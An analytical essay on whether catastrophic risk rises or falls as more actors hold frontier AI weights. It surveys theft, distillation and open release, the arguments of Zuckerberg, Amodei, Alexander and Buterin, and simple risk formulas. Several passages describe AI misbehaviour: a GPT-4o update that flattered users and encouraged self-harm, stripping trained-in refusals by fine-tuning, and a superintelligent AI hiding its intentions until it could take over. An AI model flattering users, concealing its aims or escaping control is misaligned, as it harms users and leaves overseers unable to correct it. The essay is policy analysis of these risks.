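# Does Catastrophic Risk Fall When More Actors Hold Frontier AI Weights?

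## What counts as a holder, and which catastrophes are at stake

A frontier AI model is one at least as capable as the best models of its day. Few organisations can build one, but the finished model is a set of computer files, and anyone who obtains them can copy them. If ten actors could run a frontier model today and a thousand could next year, would a catastrophe become more or less likely?

Some people expect catastrophic risk to fall if a thousand actors hold frontier AI weights, because those actors can watch, resist and defend against one another. Others expect it to rise, because any one of them might do something terrible. The question is difficult partly because "a thousand actors" can describe very different worlds. "Catastrophe" also covers several kinds of event, and more holders may make one kind more likely and another less likely.

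### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. RAND, a research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, describes them as the parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model without paying to train it again.

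A holder is an actor with its own usable copy of the model's weights. Someone who uses a company's chatbot is not a holder. They have controlled access, which means the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and can monitor, limit or cut off use. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but the developers usually keep the training data and much of the code to themselves (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

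The difference matters most when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it offered under controlled access. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month.

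A weaker remedy is for a hosting site to delete its copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. Another is a licence that forbids certain uses, though Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes that Meta's licence prohibited. Users can also disable safeguards. They can switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and can often remove trained-in refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Only one capable team has to do this, because it can then publish the stripped version for everyone else. A developer can always release a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are public.

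### Developers, copies and public release

In one version of the thousand-actor world, all thousand are independent developers that have each trained their own model and can improve it. Their models differ and probably have different flaws, and a developer that falls behind may later take the lead. Each developer also adds to the risk that a training run could produce a system nobody can control.

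In another version there are still only ten developers, but they have given copies of their weights to 990 governments, banks, hospitals and security firms that they chose. These 990 all run the same ten models, and most could not build a successor.

With unrestricted public release, a thousand holders is only a guess, since nobody counts or selects them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide the potential users of such a release into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and note that one release reaches all of them at once. This is also the version that people argue about in public, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported on an open letter about it in the summer of 2026.

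Arguments on this topic often switch from one version of the question to another. The claim that holders keep each other in check seems to require rivals of comparable strength. A thousand independent developers might meet that condition, but a thousand downloaders might not. If the claim is that defenders need good tools, giving copies to selected holders may be enough, and defenders need not train their own models. Avoiding a single point of failure requires models that differ, which copying does not provide.

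### How the number of holders changes

Independent development gets cheaper even if nobody shares anything. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months, with a wide margin of error (5.3 to 13 months), and a projection that the cost of training to a fixed level falls about a thousandfold in five years. Because the frontier also advances, the number of actors at the frontier can stay small while the number able to do a particular dangerous thing keeps growing. The number with the dangerous capability matters more for deliberate harm, while the number at the frontier probably matters more for a contest over power.

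Developers can also give copies of the weights to chosen partners or publish them, and they sometimes release a model in stages. Before publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, the Chinese company Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings, then widened access. This resembles a defender-first window, when selected defenders can use a model before the public can.

Anyone who stole a model's weights would become a holder without the developer's consent. Bengio and colleagues report that no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

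Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and it requires no break-in. Companies routinely and legitimately use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own products. A competitor can do it too, by sending a hosted model huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells access to Claude, but the NSA, CISA and FBI later made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), naming six companies, including Z.AI. Distillation produces a new model rather than a copy of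 the original weights. The new model has some of the same abilities but, Anthropic warns, probably not the same safeguards. A customer with controlled access can therefore become the holder of a substitute, meaning another model that supplies the capability the restriction was supposed to deny.

Closing one route has a limited effect because the others remain open. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models each route as having a constant yearly rate of success, independent of the others, so an actor's overall rate is the sum. Suppose, for illustration, that an actor's yearly rates are 0.1 through theft, 0.5 through distillation and 0.4 through a rival's release. The total is 1.0, and the expected wait is one year. Perfect security against theft lowers the total to 0.9 and lengthens the expected wait to 1.11 years, a delay of about six weeks. Real routes are surely not independent,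 since a crackdown on distillation might push the same actor towards theft, but the effect of closing only one is still limited.

### Four routes to catastrophe

One fear is that a company or government, or a faction within one, could use AI to gain lasting power that nobody else can resist. More holders should make this harder, and the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a lower chance of excessive concentration of power in the AI industry among the main benefits of open models. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard the spread of powerful AI as a danger and want the world to be able to halt frontier development. Yet they rate the risk of a bad "lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship, as high if the US government centralises AI and limits its spread, and only medium in a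 lightly regulated world where it spreads freely. These ratings are two people's judgement, but they matter because they come from critics of proliferation. It is still unclear how much a copy helps its holder, since many actors lack the computing power to use open models at scale.

People disagree about whether more holders would raise or lower the risk of deliberate mass harm, such as a terrorist group releasing an engineered pathogen. Those who favour few holders focus on the per-holder hazard, the chance that one holder causes a catastrophe in a given period. Even if that chance is tiny for most actors, a thousand holders are more likely than ten to include one who is malicious or reckless, and with open weights no provider monitors how the model is used. Those who favour many holders reply that releasing the weights also equips defenders, who may far outnumber attackers.

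Much then depends on whether the field is offence-dominant, meaning that a given capability adds more to the harm attackers can do than to the harm defenders can prevent. A model might be equally good at designing viruses and vaccines, but an attacker needs only one virus to work once. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, then test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people, and the model speeds up only some of those steps. For this reason, Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in defence can make a world with open models safe.

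Commey expresses the idea in symbols. Let α be the harm that one unit of capability lets attackers do, and β the harm that one unit lets defenders prevent. The ratio ω = α/β is the exchange rate between offence and defence, and a field is offence-dominant when ω is above 1. If a release gives attackers a gain of *q* and defenders a gain of *d*, harm changes by α*q* − β*d*, so it falls only when *d*/*q* is larger than ω. With ω = 3, the defenders must gain more than three times as much as the attackers. A release could still reduce harm in an offence-dominant field if the attackers mostly had substitutes already and the defenders did not.

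Loss of control differs from other catastrophes in that nobody has to intend it. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Barnett and Scher expect more holders to increase this risk indirectly, because a capable model helps its holder do AI research, which lets more actors work at the frontier and makes it harder to get them all to stop. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Some of them work at Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, and a lack of evidence is only weak reassurance about something that has not happened yet. The two positions don't directly conflict, since Barnett and Scher are worried about the number of developers, while Tse and colleagues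 compare two ways of releasing a model. Supporters of openness expect open release to reduce the risk, because some research into how models work requires the weights. Casper and colleagues note that outside researchers could study the safety of a near-frontier model once the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of R1.

The last kind of catastrophe is correlated failure, where several systems that society depends on fail in the same way at the same time because they share a cause. If every hospital and power company rents the same model from one provider, then an outage, a hack or a bad update at that provider hits them all. The many-holders side expects spread to remove this weakness, and Tse and colleagues count less dependence on any single point of failure among the benefits of open weights. They also describe how spread can bring the weakness back. When most applications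 are built on a few open base models, they inherit the same flaws, and no central host can push a fix to all of them. Hospitals that run their own copies of one model would avoid a provider's outage, but they could still all be affected by the model's mistakes at once.

### One more holder, and the total

A developer deciding whether to publish a model, and a government deciding whether to allow it, face a narrower question than how risk differs between ten actors and a thousand. They want to know the release's *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for judging marginal risk. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse, from scams to biological weapons, and found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed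 it. Two years later, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what is already available.

Substitutes reduce the marginal risk of a release, but by different amounts for different actors. In Commey's model, an actor who finds substitutes at a yearly rate λ still lacks one after *t* years with probability e^(−λ*t*), so a release adds, in expectation, only that fraction of the capability's full value. His baseline rates, which he assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders. At one year, the release adds 39% of the full value for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. For an opportunist who would never have found a substitute, it adds 100%. Commey notes that this does not show release to be the better policy, since many newly equipped opportunists can outweigh the rest. What counts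 as a substitute also depends on the task, since a model may match another at finding software flaws but fall well short of it at carrying out an entire intrusion.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best open models are only several months behind the closed frontier, so a developer can often argue in good faith that its release changes little. But each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so a long series of releases can each be judged acceptable for adding little risk while the total keeps rising. Bengio and colleagues warn of this compounding, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time as well as the latest model. If a regulator approves twenty releases that each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of catastrophe, the total increase is about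 ten points, even though each increase was small when the regulator approved it.

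## The arguments for and against many holders

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. An open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft and others, 2026), argued against restrictions. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded three days later in a post on its website.

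Most of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' freedom to choose. The safety case for many holders is older and broader than the letter. It consists of three arguments, which are easier to judge separately because each rests on different assumptions.

### Rivals can stop one actor from dominating

OpenAI began with this argument. Its founders wrote in December 2015 that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", in a statement that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced*. Two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained why in an interview that the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk thought many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected many AIs to contain the occasional bad actor, much as most humans do now, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than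 everything else. Step by step, the argument is:

1. If one actor had AI far more capable than everyone else's, it could take power that nobody could undo.
2. Actors with comparable AI and competing interests would resist such an attempt.
3. Spreading the weights keeps many actors comparable.
4. So spreading the weights makes lasting domination less likely.

Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that if governments restrict the weights, everyone who cares about money or power will try to get the full model, because it lets them do far more than a filtered service does. He expects rich companies and governments to train their own, others to use theft, bribery or blackmail, and the public to be left with the filtered service.

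Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the longest recent version of the argument for many holders in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. But equal lawyers produce fair results because there is a judge and a state that enforces the judge's ruling, and rival holders of very powerful AI might have neither.

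Alexander objected in 2015 that openness would let the most careless person in the world decide how soon an AI is run. A careful developer might test an AI for years before running it, but if that developer publishes everything, a careless one can download the AI and switch it on without those tests. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, similarly warned in an email quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) that if AI improved very suddenly, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more formally in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He accepts that openness may make it less likely that a small group monopolises AI's benefits, but argues that it could also make the race so close that a developer that accepts any delay for safety can no longer win.

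Alexander has since withdrawn part of this. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he explains that he and other early critics had pictured AI as an algorithm that, if leaked, would let anyone become a frontier laboratory. Open weights let people use a model without being able to improve on it, which he finds less frightening. This limit weakens the worry about racing, but it also weakens the argument for many holders, because someone who can't improve a model may not be much of a check on someone who can.

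Zuckerberg similarly concedes that an AI that improves itself might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, and that its owner could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. He thinks this might be prevented if several laboratories reach self-improvement at about the same time, or if companies that share his aims build so much computing capacity that most of the world's AI keeps working for individual people. Both possibilities rely on a handful of frontier laboratories and cloud companies to balance the owner's power, and the billions of people with personal agents can help only if those companies keep serving them.

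Some critics think the argument addresses the wrong danger. A writer at Platformer objected that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who has power over AI, when the AI might escape everyone's control. Zuckerberg answers that billions of people will adopt only agents they trust, so mass adoption will show that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This answer seems weak because people adopt products long before they know all the ways those products fail, and they would also adopt an AI that behaved well only while it lacked power.

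Amodei also fears domination, but he wants to prevent it by keeping particular states from becoming strong holders, whereas Zuckerberg wants more strong holders. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. Such a government need not publish anything, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He therefore wants to keep powerful chips out of China and stop the large-scale distillation of American models.

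### Defenders with the same tools can match attackers

The next argument is about deliberate attacks, and it applies even if nobody is trying to rule the world:

1. Attackers will get capable models whatever the law says, by stealing them, training them or downloading foreign ones.
2. Far more people want to prevent attacks than to carry them out, and the defenders have more money and computing power.
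3. When both sides have the same models, the larger and richer side usually prevails.
4. So giving everyone the models reduces the harm that attackers do.

Howard relied on the second of these claims when he wrote that most people would use powerful open models to create and to protect. Zuckerberg relied on the third in a 2024 essay quoted by TIME, arguing that as long as everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. In the TIME article, Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute replied that some of the large actors are themselves a danger, and that countries with weak institutions would suffer most from AI-powered attacks. The July letter's signatories say, more cautiously, that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to threats.

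Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reaches a similar policy without assuming that equal tools favour defenders. He proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, in 2023 and developed it in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they destroy, without giving more power to a central authority. He criticises those who want to decentralise AI without favouring defence. He writes that where attack is easier, there is a constant risk of either catastrophe or someone setting themselves up as everyone's permanent protector.

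In his example, a new virus appears in 2042. People already have filtered indoor air and pocket testers that can detect the virus after a software update. When 60% of people follow simple precautions, each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out within two months. The equipment people had beforehand matters more in this example than the AI.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that keeping an AI capability rare gets harder and more intrusive every year as the capability gets cheaper to reach. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", and she would use it to prepare society. In her view, restriction at best delays that spread, and its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

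The most general reply comes from Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been an example if they had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. The hypothesis is that, because some people will always have destructive motives, technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world has far stronger policing and global governance than it does now. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of 8.3 billion people contains 8,300 who would. The well-intentioned majority would help only if it could stop nearly every attempt.

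Nobody knows whether there is a black ball, but *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* applies the idea to AI. Deterrence by threat of retaliation can work between a few states, but it breaks down as the number of actors grows. If advanced AI makes even one extremely destructive weapon cheap, and nobody can defend against it, the only remedy is to stop people from getting it, however good the defences against other weapons are. An attacker can also release two engineered pandemics at once, which costs much less than preparing for two.

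The post also claims that defence spending must grow exponentially as threats multiply, while attackers' spending grows only linearly. It gives no derivation, and the claim is probably too strong, because some defences, such as filtered air, work against many pathogens at once. The argument would still work without this claim if there were just one weapon that was cheap, devastating and impossible to defend against.

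Amodei worries, for example, that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He doesn't claim to know this, but he thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and he wants developers to find out by testing models before release.

Zuckerberg is also more careful about biology than about other risks. He points out that bad actors have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change course "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says this exempts biology from the balance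 of power, and asks how reliable the strategy can be if the most dangerous use needs an exemption. Calling this an exemption is a little unfair, since Zuckerberg would still distribute the models. But his plan to adjust after harmful examples appear assumes that the first ones will be small.

### More providers and inspectors mean fewer single points of failure

The last argument concerns accidents and hidden flaws as much as malice:

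1. When society depends on a few closed models, a breach or a flaw in one of them can do damage everywhere at once.
2. Outsiders find flaws that developers miss, but they need the weights to look properly.
3. Open weights increase both the number of alternatives and the number of people inspecting them.
4. So open weights make failures rarer and less widespread.

The letter's signatories warn that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Howard had cited an earlier version of this argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warned that licensing would lead to a monoculture, in which everyone relies on the same few models. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends this into a general case for resilience, a society's ability to absorb failures and recover. It argues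 that attempts to stop AI from spreading would be hard to enforce and would leave society more brittle.

Both the signatories and Howard rely on the record of open-source software, where many people can find and fix a bug. But those fixes work because users want them and install them. Wroe points out that security experts worry mainly about deliberate misuse, and someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version and can remove safeguards that other people have added. Amodei also rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, though he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open models safer.

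The argument is stronger for inspection than for release. Bostrom's 2017 paper favours partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans without the developer publishing everything. Zuckerberg suggests that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can start securing critical systems early. These arrangements add inspectors without adding many holders. They don't help a hospital whose only AI provider goes offline, because the hospital needs an alternative.

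### A restriction needs someone to enforce it

The replies so far all favor keeping the most dangerous models in few hands. Supporters of many holders answer that someone would have to enforce this limit, and that the enforcer might be more dangerous than the models. Howard argued that a licensing board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology on Earth could become the most powerful group in the world. He also thought that an effective ban would lead to surveillance of personal computers, because people can train models together over the internet on ordinary gaming hardware.

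Buterin makes the same complaint with examples from Covid. He writes that governments had funded risky virus research that may have caused the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. A central authority trusted to manage a risk can also be its source. He adds that safety rules usually exempt the military, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

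*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* accepts much of this but still defends concentration. It predicts that the US and Chinese governments will take over the leading laboratories and then use their lead to permanently keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else. It argues that most people might still live well, because AI would make a good life so cheap that a few rulers who cared even slightly about other people's welfare could pay for everyone.

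A commenter replied that rulers also like having power over others, and that for many of them this is the stronger urge. The commenter argued that ordinary people gained political rights when firearms made them dangerous to their rulers, so cheap offensive weapons are a good thing. The post does offer a safeguard against cruel rulers, since kinder ones would hold the same weapons and could threaten to retaliate if the cruel ones moved against them or against ordinary people. But this works only if some rulers care enough to make the threat, which the commenter doubts. The commenter's conclusion about weapons is harder to accept, because a weapon that frightens a government may also let one person kill a million others.

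There are other choices besides these two. Wroe says the opposite of unrestricted distribution is regulation by accountable, elected governments, and Amodei's proposals are far from a world monopoly. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights, and says that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because biological weapons threaten China too. He doesn't say in the post who would stop a country that refused.

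Buterin himself describes an enforcer whose power is divided among three international bodies, at least one of them not connected to any military. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received new signatures from all three every week. If one body refused, all the chips would stop together, with no exemptions for favoured users. He would hold this in reserve for an emergency, when it could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The scheme could pause AI but couldn't easily be used to favour one side, which removes some of the danger of having an enforcer. It wouldn't stop models that run on consumer hardware, so Buterin calls it a temporary measure.

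### Waiting for the first moderate harm

In August 2026, Alexander took a position between the camps. He doubted that open weights could last, but he would not spend effort on banning them yet. He argued that people hate preparing for disasters and love reacting to them, citing the September 11 attacks and Covid. He thought an early campaign would use up safety advocates' political capital and probably fail. He wanted them to push for early action only where it would be too late to wait for the first "foreshock", a smaller disaster that warns of a larger one.

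He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He thinks hacking doesn't meet it, because although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He also expects time to prepare if an open model itself turns dangerous, since he estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and says the gap has held for several years.

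Bioterrorism is the difficult case. Alexander finds some comfort in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state actors, where the median death toll is zero. He also expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an early attack might then kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything. The median is a poor guide to catastrophes, however, because they are by definition rare and extreme.

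Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If noticeable attempts happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and the interval lasts *T* years, the chance of no warning is e^(−*rT*). For a one-year interval, that chance is 61% if attempts average one every two years and 5% if they average three a year. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would reduce the chance of no warning, but he offers no evidence about how quickly this would happen.

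Even a clear warning might not be enough. Nobody monitors how people use downloaded models, so investigators might not learn that AI had helped with an attack that killed two people. And if developers had already published a much more dangerous model by the time of the first attack, a ban could not recall it. Alexander's other answer is that hacking alone will get people's attention. That is plausible, but that attention would help only if governments responded by also restricting models that are dangerous in biology, before those models are public.

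His policy therefore looks reasonable for cyberattacks but much riskier for biology. He more or less admits this, and ends by apologising in advance in case the policy destroys the world.

### What the companies stand to gain

Almost everyone in the July dispute had money at stake. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, sells the chips that run both open and closed models, and many other signatories host open models or build products on them. Fortune (2025) explains that most leading laboratories keep their weights private because rivals could copy or adapt an open model and erode the developer's advantage. Meta has less to lose because its business doesn't depend on selling access to models. PPC Land notes that Meta earned $59.36 billion in advertising revenue in one quarter, and that Zuckerberg's essay about empowering individuals never mentions advertising.

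Cheap open models threaten Anthropic's sales. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. But Amodei opposes the ban that would protect his company most directly, and the testing he wants would also apply to Claude.

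OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they too depend on closed models. Their signatures may not reflect conviction, because the letter doesn't commit signatories to publishing any weights. Supporting openness also doesn't mean wanting AI developed as fast as possible. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk joined Amodei in September in calling for developers to pace AI development, and that Zuckerberg did not. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't show which claims are false.

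### The factual claims in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much danger people should accept to avoid being ruled. Much of the rest is about facts:

- **Whether a copy gives its holder real power.** Zuckerberg expects widely distributed AI to restrain governments and companies. His critics doubt that a stable balance would follow, and a holder may lack the computing power or skill to keep up with a leading developer.
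- **Whether restriction keeps models from attackers for long.** Howard thinks the weights will leak or others will train their own. Amodei thinks limits on chips and distillation can hold back even a large state.
- **Whether equal access helps defenders more than attackers.** The answer may differ between hacking and biology.
- **Whether society can prepare before a dangerous capability spreads.** Toner and Buterin think preparation can do a great deal. Amodei expects biological defence to take years.
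- **Whether having more models makes failures independent.** The signatories expect fewer single points of failure, but many holders may be running copies of the same model.
- **Whether a moderate disaster will come before an extreme one.** Alexander expects one, and expects governments to react in time.
- **Whether anyone can enforce limits without gaining the power to dominate.** Howard thinks not. Amodei and Wroe think ordinary regulation can go a long way, and Buterin thinks a divided authority could at least manage a temporary pause.

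## Formal models of risk and the number of actors

Much of the dispute is about whether a new holder adds more risk than it removes. Simple mathematical models let us calculate how strong the protective effect would have to be to reduce risk overall, but not whether the real effect is that strong.

### Independent holders

Suppose each holder has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and no holder's behaviour affects any other's. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* holders do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

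P(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, five holders give a 4.9% chance of catastrophe in a year and fifty give 39.5%. Extra years have the same effect as extra holders, so five holders would also reach 39.5% after ten years. For fifty holders to be as safe as five, each would have to cut its yearly hazard from 1% to about 0.1%.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people have the means to end it. The median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by the number of such people and by each one's yearly chance of ending it. For biotechnology, he counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a median of 3.8 years if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year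 of creating a civilisation-ending plague. If the attack also took so much money that only 2,755 people or organisations could manage it, the median would be 251 years.

These are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure, and publishing papers on genetics is very different from being able to end civilisation. Sotos counts only people who can both make and deliver the weapon, and he treats better defences as reducing that number. Similarly, if only ten of the thousand actors who hold an AI model's weights could use them to kill millions of people, the formula should use ten. Holders also differ in recklessness, and if one is certain to act, the formula makes catastrophe certain however careful the rest are.

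The risk also depends on whether the holders' failures are independent. If fifty holders all run the same model and it fails either everywhere or nowhere, the yearly chance of catastrophe stays at 1% instead of rising to 39.5%.

### How much safer each holder must become

People who favour many holders can reject the constant *p*, because they expect holders to restrain one another. Let *h*(*n*) be the per-holder hazard when there are *n* holders. The total is now 1 − (1 − *h*(*n*))^*n*, and when this is small it is close to *n* × *h*(*n*). (The shortcut fails for large totals: fifty holders at 1% would give 50%, not 39.5%.)

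If the number of holders rises from *n* to *m*, total risk falls only if *m* × *h*(*m*) is less than *n* × *h*(*n*). Rearranged, the condition is

*h*(*m*) / *h*(*n*) < *n* / *m*

For total risk to fall when the number of holders doubles, each must become less than half as dangerous. If the number rises from ten to a thousand, each must become less than a hundredth as dangerous. Even if the presence of so many others made each holder ten times less dangerous, a remarkable success for deterrence and defence, total risk would still be ten times higher than before.

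The same condition applies to small changes. The rate at which *n* × *h*(*n*) changes as *n* grows is *h*(*n*) + *n* × *h*′(*n*), where *h*′(*n*) is the rate at which the per-holder hazard changes. This is negative only if

−*n* × *h*′(*n*) / *h*(*n*) > 1

In words, when the number of holders rises by 1%, the hazard of each must fall by more than 1%.

A lower average hazard can be misleading because the total can still rise. If ten holders with a hazard of 1% each are joined by 990 careful hospitals and banks with a hazard of 0.001% each, the average falls about ninetyfold, but the sum rises from 10% to about 11% because the original ten are as dangerous as before. A newcomer lowers the total only if it reduces the risk from others by more than it adds. A security firm that used its copy to repair software everyone relies on might do so. Someone who downloads a model to write emails raises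 the total very slightly, since they add a little risk and remove none.

### Adding the risk of domination

So far the models have covered catastrophes that any one holder can cause. A toy formula can add domination, which more holders should make less likely:

R(*n*) = *a*/*n* + *bn*

In a simple model with *n* holders, total risk is *a*/*n* + *bn*. The first term is domination risk, which equals *a* when there is a single holder. The second is the risk from misuse and accidents, where *b* is the risk each holder adds. With invented values of 10% for *a* and 0.1% for *b*, the total is 10.1% for one holder, 2% for ten and 10.1% for a hundred. Total risk is lowest at *n* = √(*a*/*b*), which is ten in this example. Going from ten holders to eleven reduces domination risk by about 0.09 percentage points and increases the risk from misuse and accidents by 0.1 points.

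The early fall comes entirely from the assumption that domination risk halves whenever the number of holders doubles. The later rise comes from the assumption that the per-holder hazard, *b*, stays the same as holders are added. Neither assumption comes from observation, and the best number of holders is sensitive to both. If *b* is 1%, the best number is about three and the lowest risk is 6.3%. If *b* is 0.001%, the best number is a hundred and the lowest risk is 0.2%. Two people could therefore agree that both dangers exist, and about how bad a monopoly would be, but still disagree about whether three holders or a hundred would be best.

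The formula probably overstates the benefit of copying, because it assumes that every holder can deter or resist an actor seeking domination. If only the *m* independent developers can do that, domination risk is *a*/*m*, while the other risk still depends on all *n* holders. Suppose ten developers give copies to 990 other organisations, and each holder has a hazard of 0.1%. Domination risk stays at 1%, but the risk from misuse and accidents rises from 1% to 63%, using the exact formula because the shortcut no longer works. The overall risk would be lower if copies gave their holders some power to resist, or if the developers chose recipients with a much lower hazard. It would be higher if one developer were so far ahead that the other nine couldn't restrain it.

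### Deterrence when some actors are armed

Political scientists had a similar argument about nuclear weapons, and in one of their models risk follows a curve of the opposite shape, first rising with the number of armed states and then falling. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assumed that a conflict between an armed state and an unarmed one may turn nuclear, because the unarmed state cannot retaliate in kind. They also assumed that two armed states are unlikely to use the weapons on each other, because each fears retaliation. The danger therefore comes mostly from mixed pairs, and it disappears when every state is armed. They thought the historical record supported their assumption about deterrence, and concluded that unequal nuclear power might be more dangerous than proliferation.

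For example, ten states form 45 pairs. If one state has nuclear weapons, nine pairs (20%) are mixed, with one armed state and one unarmed. If five states are armed, 25 pairs (56%) are mixed, and if all ten are armed, none are. Assuming that every pair is equally likely to come into conflict, nuclear risk rises until half the states are armed, then falls to zero when all of them are.

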